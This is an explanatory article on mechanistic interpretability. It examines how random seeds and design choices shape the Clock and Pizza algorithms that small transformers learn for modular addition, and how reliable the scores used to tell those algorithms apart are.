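# Random-seed variation in the algorithms small networks learn, and what it means for evaluating explanations

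## What can differ between two networks trained on the same task?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the function gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Training doesn't specify how the network should compute those outputs, so two networks with the same design and training examples can both answer every question correctly but compute the answers differently. The clearest cases come from very small networks, where researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs) can inspect every weight and try every input.

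### Modular addition and the parts of a small network

The best-studied task is modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, six hours after eight is two, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Researchers usually choose a larger, prime modulus. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 59, which gives 3,481. Both numbers are small enough for a computer to check the network's answer for every pair.

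Both groups worked with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which have four parts that matter here. The embedding turns each input number into a vector, a list of 128 values in the standard version of both networks. Attention then moves information between positions by mixing the vectors of the two inputs, in proportions that can depend on the inputs. A layer of 512 neurons follows. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This operation is called the ReLU, and without it or a similar operation the layer could only add and rescale. The last part converts the neurons' values into logits, one unnormalised score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

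A training run also involves random choices. The weights need starting values, some of the sums go into the training set while the rest stay back for testing, and if the examples arrive in small batches, the batches need an order. A computer draws all of this from a random number generator, and the random seed is the number that sets the generator going. Each run produces one trained instance, and a new seed produces a new one. In the two studies above the whole training set went in at every step, so batch order played no part, which leaves the starting weights and the choice of training sums. (Analyses of a finished network can have random seeds of their own; "seed" without qualification means the seed of training.)

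A hyperparameter, by contrast, is a setting the researcher chooses on purpose: the number of layers, the learning rate, or the width, meaning the length of the vectors. If a wider network learns a different algorithm, the difference is due to width. But if changing the seed alone can change the algorithm, then the design does not determine it, and we cannot tell from the design which algorithm a given network contains. Published comparisons often vary both. Zhong and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 512 and also how much of the attention mechanism stayed switched on, so a difference between two of their networks need not come from the seed.

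### What a mechanistic explanation claims

The explanations discussed here make claims about a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, typically found as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

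Nanda and colleagues explained how a network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The embedding places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers sit in order, as on a clock face, and with k = 5 each number sits five places on from the one before. Attention and the ReLU layer combine the two inputs to get the sine and cosine for a + b. The final weights then give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

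One frequency does not separate the answers well. At k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong candidate scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the right answer's. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Three words recur in arguments about whether such an explanation is any good.

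In ablation, the researcher removes or replaces part of the computation and observes how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of the network) to zero, the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, rose from 0.00000024 to 24.3, which shows that the network relied on those heads. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

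Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that the network performs. Ablation is one way to test it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 of the 512 neurons each appeared to compute a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. They replaced those neurons' values with the formulas' values. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change, which is good evidence that the formulas describe what these neurons contribute.

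Consistency is the degree to which several networks, or several analyses, yield the same internal structure. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly each attention head attends to the immediately preceding word or word fragment in Pythia, a family of open language models with nine seeds at each of four sizes. Heads that specialise in this appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps across seeds and sizes, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

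An explanation can be faithful to one network without being consistent across networks trained on the same task. The five frequencies above faithfully describe one network, but they do not recur as a set in any of the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same design.

### Four levels of difference

Two networks trained on the same task can differ at four levels: the order of their neurons, the features they learn, the way their weights encode those features, and the procedure they carry out. Some of these differences are trivial. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between networks that match in their input–output behaviour, their computational steps, the information their representations contain, or what their individual components do.

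Two networks can differ in the order of their neurons, because neurons within a layer have no natural sequence. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the first neuron's values repeat with frequency 42. Swapping it with the second neuron, along with all of their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every logit unchanged. The same is true of attention heads. Trott points out that there is no reason to expect the first head of the third layer to do the same job in two networks, even with identical design and data. An explanation that identifies components by number, such as "head 1 in layer 3 does this", therefore applies only to one trained network.

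**Features.** The obvious example of a feature that can differ is the set of frequencies a network uses. For each of the four extra seeds, Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies the network used, then ran two ablations, one that deleted those frequencies from the logits and one that deleted everything else.

| Seed | Frequencies in use | Loss, intact | Loss, those frequencies deleted | Loss, all others deleted |
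|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

In every network, deleting the frequencies it uses ruins its performance, and deleting the rest slightly improves it. But the five networks, including the main one, use 17 distinct frequencies between them, and no frequency occurs in more than two networks. The number of frequencies per network also varies, from three to five. An ablation test that always deleted frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 would therefore cripple the main network but remove nothing that the second seed's network relies on. That result would wrongly suggest that Nanda and colleagues' explanation fails for the second seed's network. They avoided this error by identifying the frequencies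 separately for each network.

**Encoding.** Two networks can use the same features but represent them as different directions. Rotating all the embedding vectors in their 128-dimensional space leaves the outputs unchanged if every later weight matrix that reads from this space undoes the rotation and every one that writes to it applies the rotation. This holds exactly for networks without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that both groups left out. The ReLU neurons can be reordered but not freely rotated, because the ReLU acts on each value separately.

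Zhong and colleagues trained a variant in which the first and second inputs had separate embeddings. In one such network, both inputs lay on circles, but the circles were misaligned, so that on one of them the first input's 6 lined up with the second input's 3. The network still followed the same procedure as networks with a shared embedding. This shows that the encoding can vary while the procedure stays the same, but because the researchers had changed the design, it does not show how often a change of seed alone has this effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint covering a two-layer transformer and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, argues that changing the seed does change the encoding. It claims that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features in the sense that some rotation aligns their feature directions, which otherwise disagree.

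Two networks can differ in procedure, meaning the steps they use to compute the answer. Zhong and colleagues reported that some of their networks add the two angles by multiplying coordinates (the "Clock"), while others average the two input vectors and read the answer from the direction of the midpoint (the "Pizza"). Both kinds reach perfect accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether these count as two procedures.

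An accuracy test detects none of these four differences between two networks that both score 100%, because they gave the same answer to every input tested. In modular addition, the test can cover every possible input. Zhong and colleagues discarded all runs that scored below 100% on the held-back sums, and the remaining runs included both Clocks and Pizzas. Comparing all the logits, rather than only which one is highest, reveals somewhat more. Pure reordering and pure rotation leave every logit unchanged, but a change of frequency or procedure generally alters the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest, and alters it more for some sums than for others. When a task has too many inputs to list, two networks that agree on the whole test set may still disagree on other inputs.

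### From one network to "the network"

Because close study is slow, most mechanistic explanations come from one or a few trained networks, as do most of the scores researchers use to judge explanations. Yet researchers tend to present their conclusions as facts about a kind of network, such as how "transformers" add or what "the model trained on this task" does. Trott compares this to sampling. A researcher studies one member of a population and draws a conclusion about the rest, but nobody in this field has settled what the population is or what would make a sample representative. Nanda and colleagues were more careful than most, with four extra seeds and several changes of design, but their algorithm still did not describe some closely related networks. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it mixed both inputs equally whatever they were, the networks mostly learned a different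 algorithm.

The habit is reasonable if we assume the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three "deliberately speculative" claims. They had seen curve-detecting neurons in four image-recognition networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features once, in a sort of periodic table, and look them up in every new network. In their view, if it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important networks and hope that those stop changing every year.

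In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis: strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, and weak universality, in which networks share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They trained 50 networks, identical except for the seed, to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task in the same family as modular addition. By their account, every network used the same general algorithm, but the specific features it used (the counterparts of frequencies) and the number of them varied from seed to seed. They concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

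Later surveys describe this result differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites it as evidence for the weak form of universality but not the strong form. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists it among the negative findings, saying that networks with different starting weights "do not develop similar representations and circuits". Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different levels. The networks learned different features but, if Chughtai and colleagues are right, the same procedure. Much of the argument over universality similarly depends on which level is being compared. Nobody expects two networks to order their neurons the same way, and the frequencies above already rule out literally identical features. Differences in encoding may be harmless if a rotation removes them.

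The last possible difference is in the procedure the networks learn, and it matters more than the others. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the concern that if small networks trained on identical data can learn circuits with nothing in common, a large language model may hold many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them all could be hopeless. The paper argues that the Clock and the Pizza are not unrelated in this way, and that the universality hypothesis may be true.

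## What are the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and when does each appear?

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing the numbers on a circle, then use two positions on that circle to compute the position of the sum. Zhong and colleagues named both algorithms, but Nanda and colleagues had already described the Clock.

Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is the frequency. This is the angle between each number and the next, so on an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30°. The number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).

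### Clock: adding the angles

To work out 8 + 6 on a clock face, add 240° and 180°. The total of 420° is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. But the network holds coordinates, not angles, so it has to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the inputs. Two school identities do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

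The final weights then compare the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is the logit:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 + 6, the candidate answer 2 gets a logit of 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle, gets −1.

Every term in the two identities multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can compute these products, unlike a layer that only adds and rescales, because it multiplies each input's vector by a weight that depends on the inputs. So Zhong and colleagues treat attention as the part that makes the Clock possible, while Nanda and colleagues credit attention and the ReLU layer together.

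### Pizza: averaging the points

Suppose the attention weights are fixed, so that the network can only average the two input vectors. The average is the midpoint of the line between them, and it lies inside the circle. Its coordinates work out as

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket gives the midpoint's direction, which is half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front gives its distance from the centre. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210° and at a distance of 0.87. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, again the position of 2.

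Doubling the angle also removes an ambiguity. Some pairs that add up to 2, such as 0 and 2, have their midpoint at 30°, and others, such as 8 and 6, have it at 210°. All of these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and both directions double to 60°. Each answer has its own line of this kind, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. To answer correctly, the network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. Its logit is

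Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. Unless the factor is zero, it changes the highest-scoring candidate's margin but not which candidate that is. The table below shows how far the right answer's logit is above those of its neighbours, 1 and 3, for four sums whose answer is 2 (mod 12).

| Sum | Difference a − b | Pizza factor | Lead of the right answer, Pizza | Lead of the right answer, Clock |
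|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |

The factor comes from averaging, and later layers cannot easily avoid it. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four input coordinates that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b alone. They therefore identify a Pizza by this factor rather than by any particular arrangement of neurons.

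### How absolute values replace multiplication

The network still has to double an angle, and the exact formula for that, cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, involves multiplication again. The Pizza relies on an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, and differ by at most about 0.17 elsewhere. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value with just two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|.

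For 8 + 6, the midpoint has coordinates x = −0.75 and y = −0.433. The first output coordinate is |x| − |y| = 0.317. The second comes from the same operation on axes turned by 45°, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.612. Together they give an angle of 62.6°. The correct answer, 2, is at 60° and the next closest, 3, is at 90°, so the approximation is accurate enough to pick 2.

Zhong and colleagues offer this version, which needs only four absolute values, as an illustration. The networks they trained are more complicated. In one related network without attention, 44 neurons served a single circle. They wrote out the weights of all 44 and showed that the combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. They note that a network could in principle skip the doubling by scoring each candidate by the absolute value of the midpoint's component along that candidate's line, but they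 did not commonly observe this simpler method.

Why should dozens of neurons with different weights add up to a clean doubled angle? Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give an answer for transformers with constant attention. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ. It responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in that direction, and its output weights push the answer towards the direction 2φ. If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the pushes on either side balance and the total points to twice the midpoint's angle. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an exact integral. Writing θ for the midpoint's angle, it is

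∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) · cos(2φ − wc) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2θ − wc), with φ running once around the circle.

Since 2θ is w(a + b), the right-hand side is the Clock's logit times a constant, and the midpoint's distance from the centre supplies the Pizza factor. A real network approximates the area under the curve with a few hundred thin rectangles, one for each neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation error was 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They measured it on the absolute-value part of the ReLU, which doubles the angle.

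### The pairs that Pizza cannot answer

On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The Pizza factor is cos 90° = 0, and every candidate gets a logit of 0. The same happens to 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 3 and 9, 4 and 10, and 5 and 11. These six pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so a later step that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish them. The Clock adds the angles, so for 1 and 7 it gets 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

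With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, with p = 59, has circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the Pizza factor at frequency 17 is 0.03, so that circle contributes almost nothing. At frequency 3 the factor is 0.53 and at frequency 44 it is 0.34. The network adds up the logits from all its circles, and the other two decide the answer. Each circle fails on different pairs, so a few of them together can cover every sum. (This repair depends on the modulus. On a clock face, every odd frequency fails on the same opposite pairs, and every even frequency puts c and c + 6 in the same place.)

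Zhong and colleagues also found a second repair, which they call an accompanying pizza: an extra circle at twice the frequency of the first. On a clock face, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 at the same point, 60°, and 2 and 8 together at 120°. The midpoints of these pairs are now as far from the centre as they can be, and they differ. The output weights reverse the direction, from 60° to 240°, and 240° is where 8 sits on the original circle. In general, the companion circle adds a term proportional to

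−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For opposite inputs the first part equals +1, so the companion supports the right answer exactly where the main circle gives no signal. For equal inputs the first part equals −1, so the companion reduces support for the right answer where the main circle's signal is strongest. All three main circles of the p = 59 network had a companion.

### The evidence from two networks

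Zhong and colleagues tested the account on two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary attention. They trained each on 80% of the possible sums, and both learned circular embeddings. According to the account, Model A should learn the Pizza algorithm and Model B the Clock algorithm.

The correct logits give a first sign that the two models use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues arranged each model's correct logits in a grid by a − b and a + b. In Model A, input pairs with the same a − b had roughly the same correct logit, as the Pizza factor predicts. Model B's correct logits showed no such dependence on a − b.

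They then used circle isolation to cut the networks down to one circle at a time. This method keeps only two of the main directions along which the embedding vectors vary, chosen so that the numbers form a single circle. Model A answered 32.8% of all sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. As predicted, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because the Pizza account predicts which sums should fail, unlike a vaguer story about "some circular computation".

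Model B did not quite match the Clock formula either. After isolation, its correct logits varied with a + b, although the formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the model adds the angles almost perfectly but, when most of the embedding is missing, reads off the answer imperfectly in the last step.

For each of Model A's isolated circles, the researchers also compared all 59 × 59 × 59 logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance, leaving almost none for another procedure to explain. The Clock formula explained about 75%, but this is not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm, because the formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)) and overlap heavily. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula alone and found that the Clock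 formula explained 81% of their variance. The reverse test also gave 81%.

That figure, however, describes circles in isolation, and the intact network can look different. In Yip and colleagues' own constant-attention transformer, which used the same modulus, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to the doubled frequencies. For the absolute-value part of the ReLU layer alone, the order reversed, with the Pizza formula explaining 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The main computation was a Pizza, but the companion terms compensated for its weak spots so well that the final logits resembled a Clock's.

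The two groups disagree somewhat about how much the companions matter. Zhong and colleagues found that deleting them from the finished Model A lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. In a similar network stopped after 600 passes through the training data, deleting a companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. They suggest that the companions help early on, and that weight decay, a pressure towards small weights during training, later makes them nearly irrelevant. If so, the groups' results may differ because Yip and colleagues used a weight decay 200 times weaker (0.01 against 2), but neither group tested this. Accuracy can also miss some of a companion's effect, because a companion can change the margins of many sums without changing the network's answers.

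### What decides between them

Models A and B are two points on a scale. To explore the range between them, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, α. In each attention head they replaced the matrix of attention weights, M, with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, like Model B, and at α = 0 it mixes the inputs in the same way whatever they are, like Model A. The researchers trained one set of single-layer transformers at width 128 with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a second set they also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512. They sorted the results with two automatic scores, gradient symmetricity (how alike a logit's responses to the two inputs are) and distance irrelevance (how little the correct logits depend on a − b).

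Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clocks, and the boundary in the plane of width and attention rate was close to a straight line. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to competition between the linear layers and attention. Extra width gives the linear layers longer vectors to work with, but each attention weight is still a single number, so the linear layers benefit more. This explanation fits the pattern, but the sweep cannot confirm it. The size of the attention heads and the number of ReLU neurons changed in proportion to the width, so any of the three could be responsible.

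If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention (α = 1). Zhong and colleagues tried this at width 1,024 and "after several tries" obtained a network with circular embeddings that met their definition of a Pizza. Ordinary attention therefore does not guarantee a Clock. The paper doesn't report how many tries they made or how the others turned out, so we can't tell how common Pizzas are at that width.

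The boundary still appeared when the researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. But in networks without attention, joining the two input vectors end to end instead of adding them made the correct logits depend far less on a − b and made circular embeddings rarer. This makes sense, since a network that never averages its inputs has no midpoint to use.

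Some runs fell between the two types, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a network could run a Clock on some of its circles and a Pizza on others. The type can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded, so a researcher who stopped that run early might have described a different algorithm.

### Networks that are neither

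In their sweep, Zhong and colleagues compared only networks with circular embeddings, which left out most of their transformers. Only 34.31% of the single-layer models had such embeddings, as did 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Apart from the discarded runs, the networks without circular embeddings also solved the task. In some of these the numbers lay along a line, and in others along a looping curve in three dimensions. The researchers left the algorithms behind these shapes for future work.

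The researchers used a strict filter. They measured how closely the embedding followed a single cosine wave in each of the four directions in which it varies most, and required an average of at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%. A network with slightly distorted circles would fail. A network with two clean circles of nearly equal size might also fail, because the method that finds the main directions can blend their frequencies. The failed runs are therefore a mixture of truly different solutions and near misses, in unknown proportions.

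"Clock or Pizza" describes about a third of the single-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones. The claim that ordinary attention produces Clocks applies only to networks that passed the filter. It does not give the probability that a newly trained network will learn a Clock, and such a network will more likely than not fail the filter.

### What the seed alone can do

The sweep shows that a network's design strongly influences which algorithm it learns. It provides much less evidence about the seed, which almost never changed alone. Zhong and colleagues attribute the different algorithms to changes in "hyperparameters and initializations" together. Near the boundary, Clocks and Pizzas occur at similar settings, which suggests that the starting weights can determine which one appears, but the settings are not identical. The sweep did not include a direct test, which would fix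 the attention rate and width close to the boundary and change only the seed, many times.

Other groups have trained many networks with fixed settings, though not at the boundary. Yip and colleagues trained 151 constant-attention transformers that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the choice of training sums. In 100 of them, every neuron they considered had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the Pizza mechanism requires. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten of the 512 neurons. Most seeds therefore gave the same kind of computation, which is unsurprising because constant attention rules out the multiplication that a Clock gets from attention.

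Sager and colleagues found similar stability across seeds, but nearer the Clock end. Their networks had no attention, received the two inputs side by side, and added modulo 31. Within each training method, only the starting weights varied. In every network they checked, the logits for the correct answer hardly depended on a − b, so none was a Pizza. The networks were not textbook Clocks either, because with the standard training method the Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits. Most of these checks used only three to five seeds.

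The seed seems to matter more in networks with ordinary attention. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports on hundreds of networks, with the same settings within each design. The networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both of Zhong and colleagues' scores and overlapped substantially with the constant-attention networks. Changing only the seed can therefore greatly change the scores that are supposed to separate Clocks from Pizzas. It is less clear whether the seed also changes the algorithm, because the same paper argues that both designs implement the same one.

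## Do the scores that separate Clock from Pizza work on new networks?

Working out by hand how a network adds takes too long to do for every run in a sweep. Zhong and colleagues therefore turned two observations about their example Pizza (Model A) and Clock (Model B) into automatic scores, called gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The sweep's map of where Clocks and Pizzas occur is based on these scores, so it matters whether they indicate the same algorithms on networks that nobody has inspected.

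Zhong and colleagues report measured values but do not work out what a perfect Clock or Pizza would score. The ideal values, variance bound and worked examples below follow from the formulas for the two algorithms and the two scores, but do not appear in their paper.

### Gradient symmetricity

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input vector shows how the logit would change if each value in that vector rose slightly. Write Q for the logit of candidate c given the inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b for the two input vectors. Gradient symmetricity is

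s = average over triples (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

where sim is the cosine similarity: 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

An ideal Pizza scores exactly 1 because it uses only the midpoint of the two vectors. Nudging E_a therefore has the same effect as nudging E_b by the same amount, so the two gradients are identical for every triple.

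For an ideal Clock with one circle, write (a₁, a₂) for the coordinates of a, and likewise for b and c. The logit is

(a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)·c₁ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·c₂

Differentiating with respect to a₁ and a₂ gives a unit vector at the angle w(c − b), and differentiating with respect to b₁ and b₂ gives one at the angle w(c − a). The angle between them is w(a − b) for every c, so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)). On a clock face, the similarity is cos 60° = 0.5 for 8 + 6, 1 for 1 + 1, and −1 for 1 + 7. These values cancel over all pairs, so the average is 0. With several circles, the similarity is a weighted average of such cosines, so its average over all pairs is still 0.

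Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's small shortfall is unsurprising because, in a constant-attention transformer, the second input's vector also reaches the neurons through a connection that skips attention, so the network does not treat its inputs exactly alike. Model B is clearly asymmetric, but its score is a third of the way from the ideal Clock's to the ideal Pizza's.

Gradient symmetricity describes how a network combines its input vectors, so two networks with identical outputs can have different scores. Any network that uses only the sum or average of those vectors scores 1, whatever it does next, so a score near 1 is not enough to identify the Pizza algorithm. For example, a network could average the vectors, double the angle and then rescale the result to length 1. With an odd modulus, its logits would equal the ideal Clock's on every sum, but its gradient symmetricity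 would be 1.

### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct logits, one for each pair of inputs. Group the pairs by their difference d = a − b, measure the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, and average over the groups. Then divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

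In an ideal Pizza, the correct logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. All pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the numerator is 0 and so is q. In an ideal Clock, the correct logit is cos 0 = 1 for every pair. It doesn't vary within groups or overall, so q is 0/0, which is undefined. A Clock therefore has a defined distance irrelevance only when it deviates from the ideal.

This makes a high score hard to interpret. If the imperfections are unrelated to a − b, q will be close to 1, but correct logits drawn at random would also score about 0.99 with p = 59. A high score means that the Pizza's pattern is weak or absent, and doesn't indicate any pattern peculiar to the Clock.

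The difference a − b explains at most a fraction 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits. The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' means, and a − b explains only the second part. The first part is at least q² of the total, because the average of the squares of some numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Most that a − b can explain |
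|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Pizza | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Model A (constant attention) | 0.994 | 0.17 | 97% |
| Ideal Clock | 0 | undefined | nothing to explain |
| Model B (ordinary attention) | 0.334 | 0.85 | 28% |

The bound works in only one direction, so a low q on a new network does not by itself guarantee the Pizza's pattern. Suppose that all the variation in the correct logits occurred among pairs with one particular difference, and that every other correct logit equalled that group's mean. Then a − b would explain none of the variance, yet q would be 1/√59 = 0.13, lower than Model A's score. No one has reported a network like this, and in Model A the correct logits are roughly constant for each difference. Reporting the explained variance directly would avoid the problem and require no extra measurements.

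### Setting the cut-offs

Sorting networks into Clocks and Pizzas requires a cut-off for each score, and the published cut-offs are loose. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as the typical range of distance irrelevance for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical for a Clock, but they used a cut-off of 0.6 to separate the two kinds in their sweep. A network at 0.5 therefore fits their description of a typical Clock but is classified as a Pizza. The choice of cut-off matters for networks in between because, by the bound above, a − b can explain up to 84% of the variance at 0.4 and up to 64% at 0.6.

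For gradient symmetricity the cut-off was 98%, which is very close to the Pizza end of the scale. Zhong and colleagues estimated this score from 100 random triples of the 205,379 possible. That sample is large enough to tell Model A from Model B. For an ideal Clock with one circle, the typical sampling error would be about 0.07. Near the cut-off, however, one unusual triple in the sample could decide the classification, because 99 triples with a similarity of 1 and one with −1 would average exactly 0.98.

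When the two scores disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock, because multiplying the inputs, as a Clock does, should produce asymmetric gradients. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1. But symmetric gradients don't guarantee low distance irrelevance. The imaginary network that rescales its midpoint has symmetric gradients and does not depend on a − b, so under these rules it is neither a Clock nor a Pizza.

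A larger problem is that the scores began as descriptions of Models A and B, and their reference values came from the same two networks. Zhong and colleagues then applied the scores to the rest of the sweep. They inspected a few other networks closely, but they did not label a large set of held-out networks by an independent method and count how often the scores agreed with the labels. The clean transition in the sweep is some evidence that the scores measure something real, since random labels would not correlate with attention rate and width, but it doesn't give an error rate.

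### A re-test with four designs

*On the geometry and topology of representations* re-tests both scores on one-layer networks with p = 59, trained from many seeds. The networks are transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two kinds of network without attention, one that adds the two input vectors and one that joins them end to end. The team computed gradient symmetricity from all 205,379 triples instead of 100, which removes the sampling error. For each network, they recorded the average and spread of each score, over triples for gradient symmetricity and over differences for distance irrelevance.

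Of the two designs without attention, networks that add their input vectors had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, while networks that join them had the reverse. Constant-attention networks scored closer to the adding networks. Ordinary-attention networks varied widely, and their scores overlapped with those of constant-attention networks. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer better than distance irrelevance did, but neither always separated them.

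The team concludes that the scores only detect whether a neuron has different phases for its two inputs. Before the ReLU, a typical neuron in these networks computes roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b activate it most. The similarity between this neuron's two gradients is cos(φ − ψ), which is 1 when the phases match. Matching phases also make the neuron respond most strongly when a = b, which is why the logits depend on a − b. If that reading is right, the two scores are not independent evidence, and their agreement on a network is weaker evidence than it seems.

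The team measured the gap between constant and ordinary attention with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. With a Gaussian kernel, which the paper uses elsewhere, this distance can be at most √2, or about 1.41. The table gives the distances for each pair of designs, based on the average and spread of each score.

| Designs compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
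|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Adding and joining | 1.347 | 1.249 |
| Constant attention and joining | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and joining | 1.236 | 1.099 |

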